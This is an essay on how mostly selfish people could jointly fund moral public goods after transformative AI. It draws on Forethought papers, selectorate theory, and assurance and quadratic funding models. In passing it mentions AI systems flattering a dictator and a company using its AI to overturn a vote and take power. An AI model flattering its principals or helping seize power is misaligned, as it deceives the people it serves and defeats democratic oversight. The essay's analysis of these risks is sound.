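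The arguments from separability and from a large universe are about moral value, so they support linear preferences for consensium but not for self-sims. They are also about which moral views make sense, and future people may not hold those views. The case for linear preferences about self-sims is weaker, because Moorhouse and MacAskill show only that it is coherent to want twice as many copies of oneself twice as much, not that this preference will be common.

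If we remove self-sims from the main model, a person acting alone would keep buying basics until the next dollar spent on them was worth as little as a dollar of consensium. They would have to spend $10²² first, which is 100 million times all the wealth in the model. Nobody with less than that would pay for consensium on their own, so joint funding would still be necessary, though people with more would start paying for it without any agreement. Joint funding can therefore matter a great deal even if self-sims lose their appeal, but only until people are rich enough to satisfy their other wants.

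MacAskill has also proposed a moral view on which value is not linear. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), published two months after the paper on moral public goods, he argues that a universe filled with copies of the single best life would be worse than one with a wide range of excellent lives. On this view, each further experience of a similar kind adds less value, and there is a limit to how much any one kind can add. He accepts that the view violates separability but argues that it does so less severely than other views. He doesn't claim that anyone should believe it outright.

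The saturation view may not make much difference to the galaxy owners. In the version MacAskill favours, value is roughly proportional to the number of similar experiences until that number is large. Filling a million galaxies with one kind of happy life might well pass that point, but filling them with different kinds might not. Owners who held this view would want varied consensium, and might still make a lot of it.

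### Diminishing returns from both goods

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor describe themselves as "massively uncertain" about what people's preferences will be like in the long run, so they also tried models in which preferences are not linear. In one family of models, people get diminishing returns both from what they want for themselves and from the shared good. A simple example is

u = √x + k√g

Here *x* is what a person spends on their own wants, *g* is everyone's total spending on the shared good, and *k* measures how much the person cares about the shared good.

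A ruler who owns everything gains 1/(2√*x*) from the next dollar he spends on himself and *k*/(2√*g*) from the next dollar he spends on the shared good. He does best when these are equal, which happens when *g* = *k*²*x*. He therefore spends *k*² dollars on the shared good for every dollar he spends on himself, so the shared good gets *k*²/(1 + *k*²) of his wealth.

If the same wealth is divided equally among *N* people who don't coordinate, each compares the same two quantities, so total spending on the shared good is again *k*² times what one person spends on themselves. But *N* people now each spend *x* on themselves, so the shared good gets *k*²*x* out of *Nx* + *k*²*x*, a share of *k*²/(*N* + *k*²).

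If they act together, each dollar a person gives up brings *N* dollars of the shared good. The next dollar given is worth *Nk*/(2√*g*) to each of them, and they stop when *g* = *N*²*k*²*x*. The shared good's fraction of total spending is *N*²*k*²*x*/(*Nx* + *N*²*k*²*x*), which simplifies to *Nk*²/(1 + *Nk*²).

With *k* = 0.1, a thousand people and $1 million in total, the results are far apart:

| Who decides | Share for the shared good | With k = 0.1 and N = 1,000 | Out of $1 million |
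|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | k²/(1 + k²) | 1% | $9,901 |
| N people, separately | k²/(N + k²) | 0.001% | $10 |
| N people, together | Nk²/(1 + Nk²) | 91% | $909,091 |

The ruler gives almost a thousand times as much as the thousand people do when they act separately. He cares no more about the shared good than any of them does, but he already spends about $990,000 on himself, so another dollar of his own spending matters little to him. Each of the thousand has only $1,000 and would miss a dollar more than he would. Dividing the wealth therefore reduces spending on the shared good unless people can also act together. This effect doesn't appear in the main model, because the ruler and the uncoordinated people both spent nothing on consensium.

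Acting together more than makes up for the loss. There are now a thousand people with wants of their own to satisfy, but for every dollar one of them gives, the group gives a thousand. Each person's welfare rises from about 32 to about 105. The amount they give also changes smoothly with *k* and *N*, whereas in the linear model it jumped from nothing to almost everything at a threshold. Forethought finds the same order for any mixture of powers between 0 and 1: people give the most when they act together and the least when they act separately.

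### When one ruler gives more

People who act together don't always give more to the shared good than a ruler would. Forethought's appendix gives a case where each person's own wants have a sharp limit:

u = min(1, x) + kg

The first unit a person spends on themselves is worth 1, and anything beyond that is worth nothing. The value of the shared good is linear, and *k* is less than 1.

Suppose there are 1,000 units of wealth and *k* is 0.005. A ruler spends one unit on himself and the other 999 on the shared good, since he has no better use for them. Now suppose 100 people have 10 units each. If they all gave up the one unit they would spend on themselves, the shared good would get 100 more units, worth 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 to each person. That is less than the 1 each gets by keeping the unit. So even when they act together, each person spends one unit on themselves, which leaves 900 for the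 shared good, 99 fewer than the ruler spends.

In this example, people would also spend 900 on the shared good if they acted separately, because they have no other use for their nine leftover units. Acting together makes a difference only if *Nk* is greater than 1. If *k* were 0.02, a unit from each person would be worth 2 to each of them, so together they would put all 1,000 units into the shared good. A ruler with the same preferences would still keep one unit for himself.

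The ruler gives more when *k* is 0.005 only because 99 other people have nothing to spend on their own wants. Someone who cares about those people as well as the shared good may think this is a bad way to raise the extra 99 units. The difference also matters less as wealth grows. With a million units, the ruler would give 999,999 and the hundred people together would give 999,900. If AI makes people enormously rich, such a gap may hardly matter, unless the limit on what they want for themselves rises with their wealth.

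### People who give a fixed share

The argument is weakest for people who spend a fixed share of their money on moral causes, however much good that money does. Forethought acknowledges that people behave roughly this way today. They rarely give a larger share of their income after learning that some charities are far more effective than they had thought. Karlan and List's donors also fit this description, since they gave no more at a 3:1 match than at 1:1.

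A person might behave this way because of an internal compromise, much as in Wei Dai's picture of people as collections of factions. Forethought models this with a standard theory of bargaining due to the mathematician John Nash, in which two sides choose the split that gives the highest product of their gains. For example, suppose a person's selfish side gains *x*⁰·⁹ from the money it gets, and the altruistic side gains *g*⁰·¹. They then choose the split with the highest value of

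x⁰·⁹ × g⁰·¹

which gives 90 percent of the money to the selfish side and 10 percent to the altruistic side.

If an agreement with other people brings *N* dollars to the cause for every dollar a person gives, the altruistic side's gain becomes (*Ng*)⁰·¹, so the product is *N*⁰·¹ times what it was. Multiplying every outcome by the same number doesn't change which one is highest, so the person still gives 10 percent. Dividing wealth differently doesn't change the total given either, because rich and poor people give the same share.

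Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor note in a footnote that *g* in this calculation is only what the person gives. The good is therefore "not really a public good anymore", since each person values only their own contribution. This is the same as the warm-glow motive in Andreoni's model, so joint funding has no free-riding to overcome.

Joint funding helps again if people care about the total given. Suppose each person's welfare is ln *x* + *k* ln *G*, where *x* is what that person keeps and *G* is the total everyone gives. A ruler would give *k*/(1 + *k*) of his wealth. If *N* people act separately, each stops giving when *G* = *kx*, so the cause gets only *k*/(*N* + *k*) of their combined wealth. If they act together, they stop at *G* = *Nkx*, and the cause gets *k*/(1 + *k*), the same share the ruler would give. With *k* = 1/9 and a thousand people, that share is 10 percent, compared with about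 0.01 percent when people act separately.

These people gain a lot from acting together, but even a larger group would never go beyond 10 percent. Christiano's nobles had preferences of nearly this form, with *k* equal to 1, so they wanted no further tax once their share of all income had fallen to half, however many nobles there were. The prediction that mostly selfish people would spend almost everything on a shared good therefore depends on returns diminishing more slowly than in the kingdom.

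The share that people give can also rise as they become richer. If a person's altruistic side has linear preferences and the selfish side gains ln(1 + *x*) from *x* units, the same bargaining rule gives the altruistic side about 77 percent of a budget of 100 units and about 92 percent of a budget of a million. People who seem to give a fixed share at today's wealth might therefore give a larger one after transformative AI, although today's billionaires show little sign of doing so.

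It is also unclear how many people care only about their own contribution. Few of the Pittsburgh students who bought books for children seemed to care only about that. If most people are like them, a fixed-share model leaves out the part of their motivation that joint funding could draw on. But caring about one child's books is very different from caring about the total amount of happiness in a million galaxies.

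## One ruler or ten billion: how widely power should be spread, and who can tax

Mostly selfish people will fund a shared good only if there are enough of them and something stops them from backing out. Forethought therefore recommends spreading power widely after transformative AI while keeping a government that can tax. Both are needed, because a single ruler would keep making self-sims, and so would millions of people who couldn't act together.

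### How many people it takes

Suppose each person values a dollar spent on the shared good at *m* times a dollar spent on their own private good. If *N* people each give up a dollar, each loses 1 and gains *mN*. The agreement is worth making if *mN* is at least 1, which means

N ≥ 1/m

For the galaxy owners, *m* was one in a thousand, so they needed at least a thousand people. Forethought's main model required 5 billion people. According to the paper, ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible, and ratios of a few billion are somewhat plausible.

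This condition assumes that everyone is equally rich. If wealth is unequal and everyone pays the same percentage, a person gains from the tax only if they own less than a fraction *m* of all wealth. If *m* is one in a thousand, someone who owned a tenth of the galaxies would oppose the tax, even if a million other people shared the rest.

In Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, published in April 2026, Mia Taylor asks how many powerholders would be best for the long-run future. A powerholder is a person with a real share of control over how future resources are used. Since nobody knows *m*, she spreads it log-uniformly between one in a million and one, so that each tenfold range is equally likely. For example, *m* is as likely to lie between one in a million and one in 100,000 as between a tenth and one. There are six such ranges, so the chance that *N* people would gain from funding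 the good together is

log₁₀(N)/6

| Powerholders | Chance that joint funding is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 83% |
| 1 million | 100% |

Going from one powerholder to a thousand helps as much as going from a thousand to a million. Beyond a million there is no further gain, but only because Taylor assumes *m* is never lower than one in a million. She doubts that preferences much weaker than that differ from having none, and thinks people who cared so little about a universal good could probably find a better deal within a smaller group. But in the main model of the earlier paper, which she co-wrote, *m* is one in 5 billion. If her range ran down to one in 10 billion, a million powerholders would have only a 60 percent chance of finding joint funding worthwhile. The formula also leaves out the difficulty of getting people to pay once they know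 a deal would benefit them all.

### Rare people who could do great good or harm

Overall, Taylor estimates that between 10,000 and a million powerholders would be best. This depends partly on the chance of including a few "bodhisattvas", a Buddhist term she uses for people who are highly motivated to pursue the correct values. If most powerholders would be content with a good life in the Milky Way, distant galaxies would be cheap, and a bodhisattva could buy a lot of them. The only competition would come from rivals who want the same galaxies for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or untouched wilderness.

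In this model, the value of the future is the bodhisattvas' share of what they and their rivals own. If bodhisattvas and rivals each make up one in 10,000 people, the expected share is about 9 percent with a thousand powerholders, 43 percent with 10,000 and 50 percent with 100,000. Beyond that, adding powerholders doesn't help, because it brings in as many rivals as bodhisattvas.

Nobody knows the true rates. Taylor multiplies rough ranges for how many people are committed enough to doing good, how many of those would reflect well, and how many of those would start from the right intuitions. This gives a range from one person in four to one in a million. If only one person in a million is a bodhisattva, there must be about a million powerholders before one of them is likely to be a bodhisattva. If more than a tenth of powerholders are rivals, a few bodhisattvas achieve little, and most of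 the good has to come from joint funding.

A larger group is also more likely to include a destroyer, someone willing to ruin the future for everyone. A destroyer might, for example, trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy the universe. Taylor puts the rate of destroyers between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million, again log-uniformly, which she calls a wild guess. The chance of at least one destroyer is about 9 percent with 10,000 powerholders and 56 percent with a million. When she adds destroyers to the model of bodhisattvas and rivals, the best number of powerholders is about 10,000. But she gives this result less weight because she thinks it unlikely that one person could do so much damage before others stopped them.

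Powerholders might also reflect better on their values in a larger group. A dictator may hear only from people who depend on him and AI systems that flatter him. Sharing power among tens or hundreds of equals who disagree would largely solve that problem. A group of thousands might include someone with a rare moral view that the others would accept once they understood it, or someone who would have AI develop the best version of every known moral view. Taylor guesses that between one in 10 and one in 10,000 people would do the latter, so she expects this benefit to stop growing at about 10,000 powerholders.

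Some models put the best number of powerholders near 10,000 and others near a million, which is roughly how she arrives at her range. She suspects that the best number is higher, because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of person who tends to seize it. She concludes that preventing a small group from taking over with the help of AI matters more than preventing milder concentration, such as rising wealth inequality. The table supports this. Reducing the number of powerholders from a billion to a million doesn't lower the chance that joint funding is worthwhile, but reducing it to ten lowers that chance by five-sixths.

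These estimates assume that powerholders differ from one another as much as people picked at random from the world's population. Taylor considers this a major limitation, especially for small groups, because the employees of one AI company or the officials of one government would have much more in common.

### Groups that break away

People who have a lot in common may prefer to fund something that only they value. Forethought imagines 10 billion people, a billion of whom are nationalists from the same country. Each nationalist values a unit of self-sims at 1, a unit of benefit to the nation at 0.01 and a unit of consensium at 0.0001. If everyone in the world spends a dollar on consensium, each nationalist gains 10 billion × 0.0001, or 1 million. If the billion nationalists each spend a dollar on the nation instead, each gains 1 billion × 0.01, or 10 million, so they would rather make a deal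 among themselves.

These nationalists value their nation 100 times as much as consensium, so they prefer their own deal whenever they make up more than 1 percent of the population. Adding more people in the same proportions makes no difference.

Taylor suggests in a footnote that a larger population can make such side deals more likely, but her example doesn't work. Ten people from ten nations value copies of themselves at 1, national glory at 0.8 and hedonium, her name for whatever produces the most pleasure, at 0.11. She then doubles the group to twenty, with two people from each nation, and concludes that each pair would prefer to fund national glory. In fact they would still prefer hedonium:

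| Group | Each person's value if compatriots fund national glory | Each person's value if everyone funds hedonium |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people from 10 nations | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 20 people from 10 nations | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 people from 5 nations | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Ten people in five national pairs would switch to national glory, because each nation is now a fifth of the group instead of a tenth. With these values, people switch when their nation's share of the group passes about 14 percent.

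One pair can still gain by funding national glory while the other eighteen people keep funding hedonium. Each member of the pair then gets 1.6 + 18 × 0.11 = 3.58, compared with 2.2 if all twenty fund hedonium. So groups can free-ride, just as individuals can, and a government that covers only one nation won't stop that nation from doing so.

A million powerholders from all over the world might therefore fund something that almost anyone would value, while a million citizens of one dominant country might spend everything on national glory. Taylor isn't sure that spending on national glory would be bad if nothing has value beyond what people want, since the citizens would get more of what they want. But it would be a great loss if flourishing lives matter more than national glory, regardless of who wants them.

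### One government or many

Forethought warns against a future in which individuals fully control their own resources, or in which there are millions of independent states that nobody can compel to contribute. It prefers one government that can tax, or a fairly small number of them. Such governments could also pay for protection against dangers like vacuum decay.

If preferences are linear, the number of governments can be larger than this suggests. A government's citizens gain from funding the good as long as there are at least 1/*m* of them, whatever other governments do. With *m* at one in a million, 10 billion people could live under a thousand governments with 10 million citizens each, and a dollar from every citizen would still be worth $10 to each of them. Forethought's main model would allow at most two governments. And if the good has diminishing returns, each government may hold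 back in the hope that others will pay. Christiano similarly imagined rich countries giving far more aid under a treaty than they would alone.

A single government has its own dangers, because people have nowhere else to go if it makes a terrible mistake. In *Liberalism Forever*, an August 2026 defence of markets and democracy, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib discuss the related claim that AI could allow one "dominant institution", with unchallenged economic and military power, to fix its values permanently. They reply that no such institution has ever existed, and that elections, individual rights and the separation of powers help to prevent one. But a world government able to tax every galaxy would come close to being such an institution.

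One vision of the future has many levels of government, and the levels that cover more territory make weaker demands. This would make a dominant institution less likely, but it would also leave the broadest level, which is best placed to fund what everybody values, with the least power to tax.

Goldstein and Salib also object to giving everyone an equal share of space. Anyone who needed many small shares would have to bargain with many owners, any of whom could hold out for more, although this would be less of a problem if AI made bargaining easier. If everyone owned space in common, nobody would have much reason to develop it. They prefer medium-sized holdings, even if these go to whoever arrives first, and expect trade to move resources to the people who value them most. They point out that John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither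 man's company dominates world markets today.

But trade won't solve the galaxy owners' problem. An owner who sells to the highest bidder will probably sell to someone who wants the galaxy for private ends, because everyone values consensium much less than private uses. Joint funding depends on how widely people share the vote on taxes. Even if a hundred owners held all the galaxies, a million voters could tax them to pay for consensium.

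This assumes that the government still answers to its voters. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that a state living mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens, as is the case in some oil-rich states. Goldstein and Salib, who criticize the paper, reply that the Gulf states own their oil and need few citizens to extract it, whereas a state that taxed privately owned AI would still depend on the owners. They argue that even if one company owned all AI labour, a majority could vote to seize its wealth and share it out. That would work only if the company couldn't use its AI to overturn the vote, and this kind of takeover is what Taylor most wants to prevent.

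AI systems may also become voters. Goldstein and Salib note that if every AI had a vote, whoever could buy the most computing power could create the most voters. They suggest capping the AI share of the vote, or denying the vote to AIs designed to carry out a particular person's wishes. Without such rules, a million AI voters might all want a shrine to the same man, and they would have no need to support a good that anyone else valued.

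### Would an elected leader pay for it?

Forethought mostly considers what voters would want from a government. Goldstein and Salib start from what leaders want, which they take to be staying in power. They draw on selectorate theory, which distinguishes the selectorate from the winning coalition. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, defines the selectorate as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition as the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs. In a democracy with majority rule, the winning coalition is just over half of a large selectorate. An autocrat may have a large selectorate but need only a few supporters.

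Suppose a leader has $1 million to spend, either on cash for supporters or on clean water that is worth $5 to every resident. If he needs only 100 supporters, he can give each of them $10,000, so he has little reason to fund water. If he needs 500,000, the cash comes to $2 each, and clean water wins him more support. Water becomes the better choice once he needs more than 200,000 supporters. Consistent with the theory, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita found in *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance* that districts with smaller winning coalitions received more of what they class as private goods, such as vouchers for maize.

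Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why this incentive should weaken in the far future. But their examples of public goods, such as roads, education and new technology, are things people use. It is unclear whether a leader would also spend money on flourishing lives in a galaxy that no voter will ever visit.

In principle, a leader's spending depends on how many supporters he needs to stay in power. If he divides a fixed sum among *W* supporters, each gets 1/*W* of it to spend privately. If he spends it all on the shared good, each supporter values that at *m* times the whole sum. The shared good therefore wins more support once *W* exceeds 1/*m*, which is Taylor's threshold with the winning coalition in place of the population. A dictator who rules 10 billion people but needs only a hundred generals will spend like the head of a group of a hundred. Under majority rule, the winning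 coalition is about half the voters, so the electorate must be about twice as large as her formula suggests.

This works only if voters reward leaders for providing moral goods as much as they value those goods. Voters can see whether a road exists, but they could not check whether a leader had kept a promise about a galaxy a million light years away, because its light takes a million years to arrive. The leader might gain as much from announcing the spending as from doing it.

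Foreign aid is the nearest available test, since it pays for benefits to people who can't vote in the donor country. Selectorate theory explains aid without appealing to moral concern. *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2007) argues that leaders with large coalitions are likely to give aid when they can get valuable policy concessions in return. *A Political Economy of Aid* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2009) models such deals and finds that they benefit the leaders of both countries but harm the recipient's citizens. Voters in the donor country get a policy they want, but the poor may end up worse off.

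AidData's *Bad Behavior, Good Politics, and Ideas* contrasts this account with that of Maurits van der Veen, who thinks a country's pattern of aid depends on what its political elite thinks aid is for. If he is right, moral ideas can influence spending even when they win few votes. Voters can also bypass their leaders, as Californians did when they voted directly on cages for hens. But if aid is mostly a way to buy concessions, a large electorate won't be enough to make leaders fund goods that nobody uses.

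### Taxing people who reject the goal

Some people will sincerely see no benefit in the shared good. Philosophers call them honest holdouts, as opposed to free-riders. Bieber and de Jongh (2023), in *Reconfiguring essential and discretionary public goods*, give the example of a hermit who has no use for city parks. A tax for parks costs the hermit little, but the 99 percent tax in Forethought's main model would cut an honest holdout's welfare from 260 to 10.

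Worse, a majority may vote to fund a good even when the minority loses more than the majority gains. Suppose 1,500 people each own a galaxy, and each values a galaxy of their own self-sims at 1,000. Of these people, 900 value each galaxy of consensium at 1, and the other 600 don't value it at all. The 900 wouldn't fund consensium by themselves, because each would give up 1,000 to get something they value at 900. But if they can tax everyone, they get 1,500 galaxies of it, so they vote for the tax. Each of them gains 500 and each of the other 600 loses 1,000, so the gains total 450,000 and the losses total 600,000.

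Unlike the majority that Milton Friedman feared, this one pays the tax too, and may sincerely believe that it is doing good.

A cost-benefit test would block this tax, but it wouldn't always protect the minority. If 1,200 of the owners valued consensium, their gains would total 600,000 and the others' losses only 300,000, so the tax would pass the test even though 300 people would lose everything they wanted. Anomaly (2015), in *Public goods and government action*, observes that when some people regard a public good as harmful, providing it looks more like redistribution than mutual benefit. Moral goods are especially likely to provoke such opposition. For example, someone who wants space left untouched would consider it harmful to fill a galaxy with happy civilizations.

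Some philosophers would reject the tax even if the gains were larger. As Bieber and de Jongh report, John Rawls thought that the state had no more right to make people pay for benefits they didn't want than to make them cover other people's private expenses. He at first wanted unanimous consent for public goods that justice does not require, but later accepted a majority vote. Robert Nozick argued that even someone who enjoys a public broadcast owes nothing for it unless they agreed to pay.

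Many philosophers accept forcing people to contribute to essential public goods, meaning those that justice requires, but are more doubtful about doing so for discretionary ones. On most views, relieving extreme poverty is a strong candidate for an essential good because it meets basic needs. Filling distant galaxies with people who would otherwise never exist looks discretionary, since nobody there is in need now.

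Bieber and de Jongh argue that such labels depend on circumstances. Internet access was a luxury in the early 1990s but has arguably become a basic need, and a city park may be essential only if people have no other access to nature. Perhaps future people will regard creating flourishing lives as a duty of justice. But if a majority can turn its moral goal into an essential good just by believing that justice requires it, the distinction does little to protect people who disagree.

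In *Concerning Publicized Goods* (2020), the philosopher Vaughn Bryan Baltzly makes a similar complaint about the usual argument that governments should provide public goods because markets won't. Baltzly points out that the same argument would also justify Confederate monuments or lilac-scented air everywhere. The argument needs a further test of which goods are worth having. A vote is one such test, but it can let a majority impose its tastes on everyone else.

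Constitutions can limit what a majority may do. Goldstein and Salib mention voting rules that protect minorities, as in the US Senate, and rights that ordinary laws cannot override, as in the Bill of Rights. If taxes for moral goods needed a two-thirds vote, the 900 owners could not pass them, because they make up only 60 percent. A cap on such taxes would let every holdout keep a reasonable share.

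Exempting honest holdouts would solve the problem more directly, and the others might lose little by it. If 900,000 of the million galaxy owners valued consensium, they could exempt the other 100,000 and still be 900 times better off. However, the essay *Opting Out* notes that free-riders would have a reason to opt out too. A government could instead make objectors give the same amount to another public cause. They would save nothing by lying, and nobody would have to fund something they opposed. But nationalists might all choose their own nation, which would make it easier for groups to break away.

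A government that ignores objectors may also find it harder to collect taxes. Muñoz-Sobrado (2025), in *Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity*, models citizens who partly ask themselves what would happen if everyone hid as much income as they do, much like Fosgerau and Weibull's moral shoppers. His citizens all value public spending equally, but his formula also predicts how two people who disagree about its value would behave. Suppose a dollar in tax from everyone buys something worth $1.50 to the first person and nothing to the second. With a 30 percent tax and some of the paper's illustrative values for morality and enforcement, the first reports 79 percent of her income and the second 70 percent. The most the government could raise would be 43 percent higher if everyone were like the first than if everyone were like the second. To collect as much from people who reject its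 goals, the government would have to enforce the tax more harshly.

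## A contract that binds only if enough people sign

If people could fund moral public goods by signing contracts, nobody would have to pay for a goal they rejected, and no government would need the power to tax galaxies. Forethought's researchers at first hoped this would work, because superintelligent AI should make deals much easier to negotiate and enforce. They came to doubt it because people can still gain by not signing while others do.

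### The mayor's offer

In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, Tabarrok (1998) imagined a town that must build a dike six feet high to hold back a river. A lower dike would be useless. Each resident has a reason to stay at home whatever he expects the others to do. If they stay at home, his effort would be wasted, and if they build the dike, he will be just as dry without working. In Tabarrok's figures, a resident who works alone ends up 100 worse off. If everyone works, each person gains 900, and someone who stays at home while the others build gains 950.

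An assurance contract is a promise to contribute that binds only if enough others make it too. The mayor might ask volunteers to meet at the town hall and start work only if enough of them come, so that nobody risks wasted effort. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter offer a similar guarantee by returning people's money if a project misses its target. Cason's *Better Coordination, Better Crowdfunding* reports that most crowdfunding campaigns still fail, partly because people wait to see whether others will give.

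The mayor's offer still lets a resident stay at home and hope that enough others will come. The mayor could prevent this by building the dike only if everyone in town agrees to help. A resident who refuses then gets no dike, so he does better by agreeing if everyone else does.

But if the contract needs every signature, one refusal stops the dike from being built and the town floods. With 25 residents, there are more than 33 million possible combinations of yes and no, and only one of them gets the dike built. The problem gets worse as the group grows. If each of the million galaxy owners had a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, perhaps through stubbornness or a misunderstanding, such a contract would fail 63 percent of the time.

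### Settling for 90 percent

A lower threshold allows a few refusals, but it also gives people a reason to refuse. Forethought models 1,000 people who each value a dollar spent on consensium at one cent. If at least 900 of them sign a contract, each signer pays $1. For simplicity, Forethought assumes that any money beyond the first $900 is wasted. The $900 of consensium is worth $9 to each person, so if the contract succeeds, a signer gains $8 and a non-signer gains $9.

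One person's signature makes the difference only if exactly 899 of the other 999 sign, in which case it gains her $8. If 900 or more of the others sign, she pays $1 for something she would have had anyway. If fewer than 899 sign, the contract fails whatever she does. She is therefore indifferent between signing and refusing when

8 × Pr(X = 899) = Pr(X ≥ 900)

Here X is the number of other people who sign. If each of them signs with probability *p*, X has a binomial distribution with 999 trials. (The paper prints 899, apparently by mistake, since 899 people could not supply 900 signatures.) The two sides are equal when *p* is about 89.5 percent. If everyone signs with that probability, nobody can gain by acting differently, and the contract succeeds about a third of the time.

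The model has other stable outcomes. If exactly 900 people sign and 100 refuse, nobody has a reason to change their mind. But everyone would rather be one of the 100, and the contract doesn't determine who gets to refuse.

In a larger example, 100 million people each value a dollar of consensium at a thousandth of a cent, and the contract needs 90 million signatures. If it gets them, each signer pays $1 and everyone gets $900 worth of consensium. On average, it falls only about 9,000 signatures short. Forethought puts the chance of success at 0.001 percent, but a normal approximation to the same equation gives about 0.1 percent. The correction doesn't affect the paper's conclusion, because a deal that offers everyone $900 for $1 still fails about 999 times in 1,000.

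The same method gives a better result for the galaxy owners:

| People | Value of $1 of consensium to each | Benefit to each if the contract succeeds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 cent | $9 | about 33% |
| 1 million (the galaxy owners) | 0.1 cents | $900 | about 81% |
| 100 million | 0.001 cents | $900 | about 0.1% |
| 100 million | 0.1 cents | $90,000 | about 99% |

People in the second and third rows face the same bargain, but in the larger group each signature is much less likely to decide the outcome. A tax becomes worthwhile once there are 1/*m* people, where *m* is again the value of a dollar of the shared good relative to a dollar of one's own. A contract with a 90 percent threshold has an even chance of success only when there are about 0.17/*m*² people. If *m* is one in a thousand, the tax needs 1,000 people and the contract needs about 175,000. So contracts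 might work for the galaxy owners, but they would have practically no chance in Forethought's main model, where *m* is one in 5 billion.

### Paying people when the deal fails

Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract, which pays the signers a bonus if too few people sign. Kling's *High Fixed Costs and Public Goods* quotes his example of a good that costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. Suppose an entrepreneur promises to provide it if all ten sign and pay $80 each, and to give each signer $5 if anyone refuses. A person who signs gains $20 if the other nine also sign and $5 if any of them refuses. A person who refuses gains nothing in either case, so signing is better whatever she expects the others to do.

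If everyone sees this, all ten sign and the entrepreneur never pays a bonus. He could charge each person almost $100 and make nearly $200, though Tabarrok expects competition to push the price down towards $80. In *Making Markets Work Better*, Tabarrok (2017) treats the idea as a reply to Hume, who thought a thousand neighbours could never agree to drain a meadow.

In laboratory tests, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, found that bonuses for early contributors made projects more likely to reach their targets. The same economists then tested bonuses in another laboratory experiment, where a buyer needed several owners to agree to sell and an owner who held out could earn more than one who sold. By the second half of the sessions, bonuses had raised sales by 35 percent and nearly doubled how often enough owners agreed, according to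 *Breaking Ground* (2026), a post on Marginal Revolution, a blog that Tabarrok co-writes.

Forethought expects bonuses to help only slightly with large groups. People refuse mainly because they hope others will fund the good without them, and a bonus paid only if the deal fails doesn't reduce that hope.

In Forethought's model, how much a bonus helps depends on who pays for it. An outsider could pay, as the researchers do in laboratory experiments. Promising every signer 10 cents if the contract failed would then raise the chance of success for the 100 million people in the third row from 0.1 percent to about 16 percent, but the outsider would owe about $9 million each time the contract failed. An organiser could try to recover this money by spending less of the proceeds on consensium when a contract succeeded, but that would make success worth less to everyone. With a 90 percent threshold,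 no bonus funded this way could raise the chance above about 0.1 percent.

### Matching many small gifts

Quadratic funding, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in a paper published in 2019, needs even more outside money. People give what they like to a project, and a matching fund tops up their gifts so that the project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Each *c* is one person's gift. If one person gives $100, the project gets $100 and there is no match. If 100 people give $1 each, it gets 100², or $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the matching fund.

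The formula rewards projects that many people want, and it gives each person a reason to contribute. If one of the 100 donors adds a cent, the project gets about a dollar more, so each donor gets the same 100-to-1 return as if they had all agreed to give together. When people respond to these incentives, the project gets the amount of funding that satisfies Samuelson's condition.

But if a million galaxy owners each gave $1, the formula would set consensium's funding at $1 trillion, and their gifts would cover only a millionth of it. Forethought doubts that anyone but a government that collects taxes could provide the rest.

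Gitcoin, a platform that supports open-source software, has used quadratic funding since 2019 and has distributed tens of millions of dollars. Donors provide a fixed matching pool, and Gitcoin scales down the matches to fit it, which weakens the incentive to give. It has also had to guard against people who split a gift among fake accounts, since under the full formula $100 divided among 100 accounts would become $10,000. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a study of markets in which AI agents act for people, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) warn that such agents will make fake identities harder to detect.

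### When only you know what you would pay

The entrepreneur in the ten-person example knew that the good was worth $100 to each person. Tabarrok also considered what happens when only each person knows what the good is worth to them. Suppose each person's value is somewhere between nothing and $1, with every amount equally likely. The entrepreneur then makes the most profit by requiring about half of them to sign. The contract succeeds only half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce.

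*scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a LessWrong post, finds that the entrepreneur's profit grows only with the square root of the number of people, not in proportion to it as Tabarrok thought. A good that a million people value in this way is worth about $500,000 to them in total, but the entrepreneur can expect to raise only about $200 after paying any bonuses. He can get people to pay only to the extent that each thinks their own signature might decide the result, and in a large group it hardly ever does.

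Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved a more general result about yes-or-no decisions that require everyone's agreement. Each person knows only what a yes would be worth to them, which may be negative, and one person's value reveals nothing about another's. As the number of people grows, the chance that they will say yes when yes is the efficient choice falls towards zero. In one of the paper's examples, this happens even though everyone knows that yes is efficient.

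People fail to agree because they can contribute less by understating how much they value the good. In a small group, one person doing this might ruin the deal. In a large group, one person is so unlikely to ruin it that nearly everyone understates how much they value the good, and together they offer too little.

The result depends on people's values being private and independent. If an organiser could predict what each person would pay, people couldn't gain by understating it. The LessWrong post suggests that advanced AI might do better, both for this reason and because AI agents could read one another's code.

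### Staying away from the table

People may fail to reach a good deal even when they know one another's values and can bargain for free. The economist Ronald Coase is famous for the idea that people will reach an efficient deal if bargaining costs nothing, no matter who starts with which rights. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, objected that a deal is voluntary only if people can choose whether to take part in the bargaining.

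Suppose each galaxy owner first decides whether to join the negotiations, and those who join then make whatever deal is best for them. Any group of more than 1,000 will agree to fill their galaxies with consensium. If all million join, any one of them would do better to leave, because the other 999,999 would still make the deal. The same is true when 999,999 are left, and so on until there are only 1,001. None of those will leave, because the remaining 1,000 would have nothing to gain from a deal.

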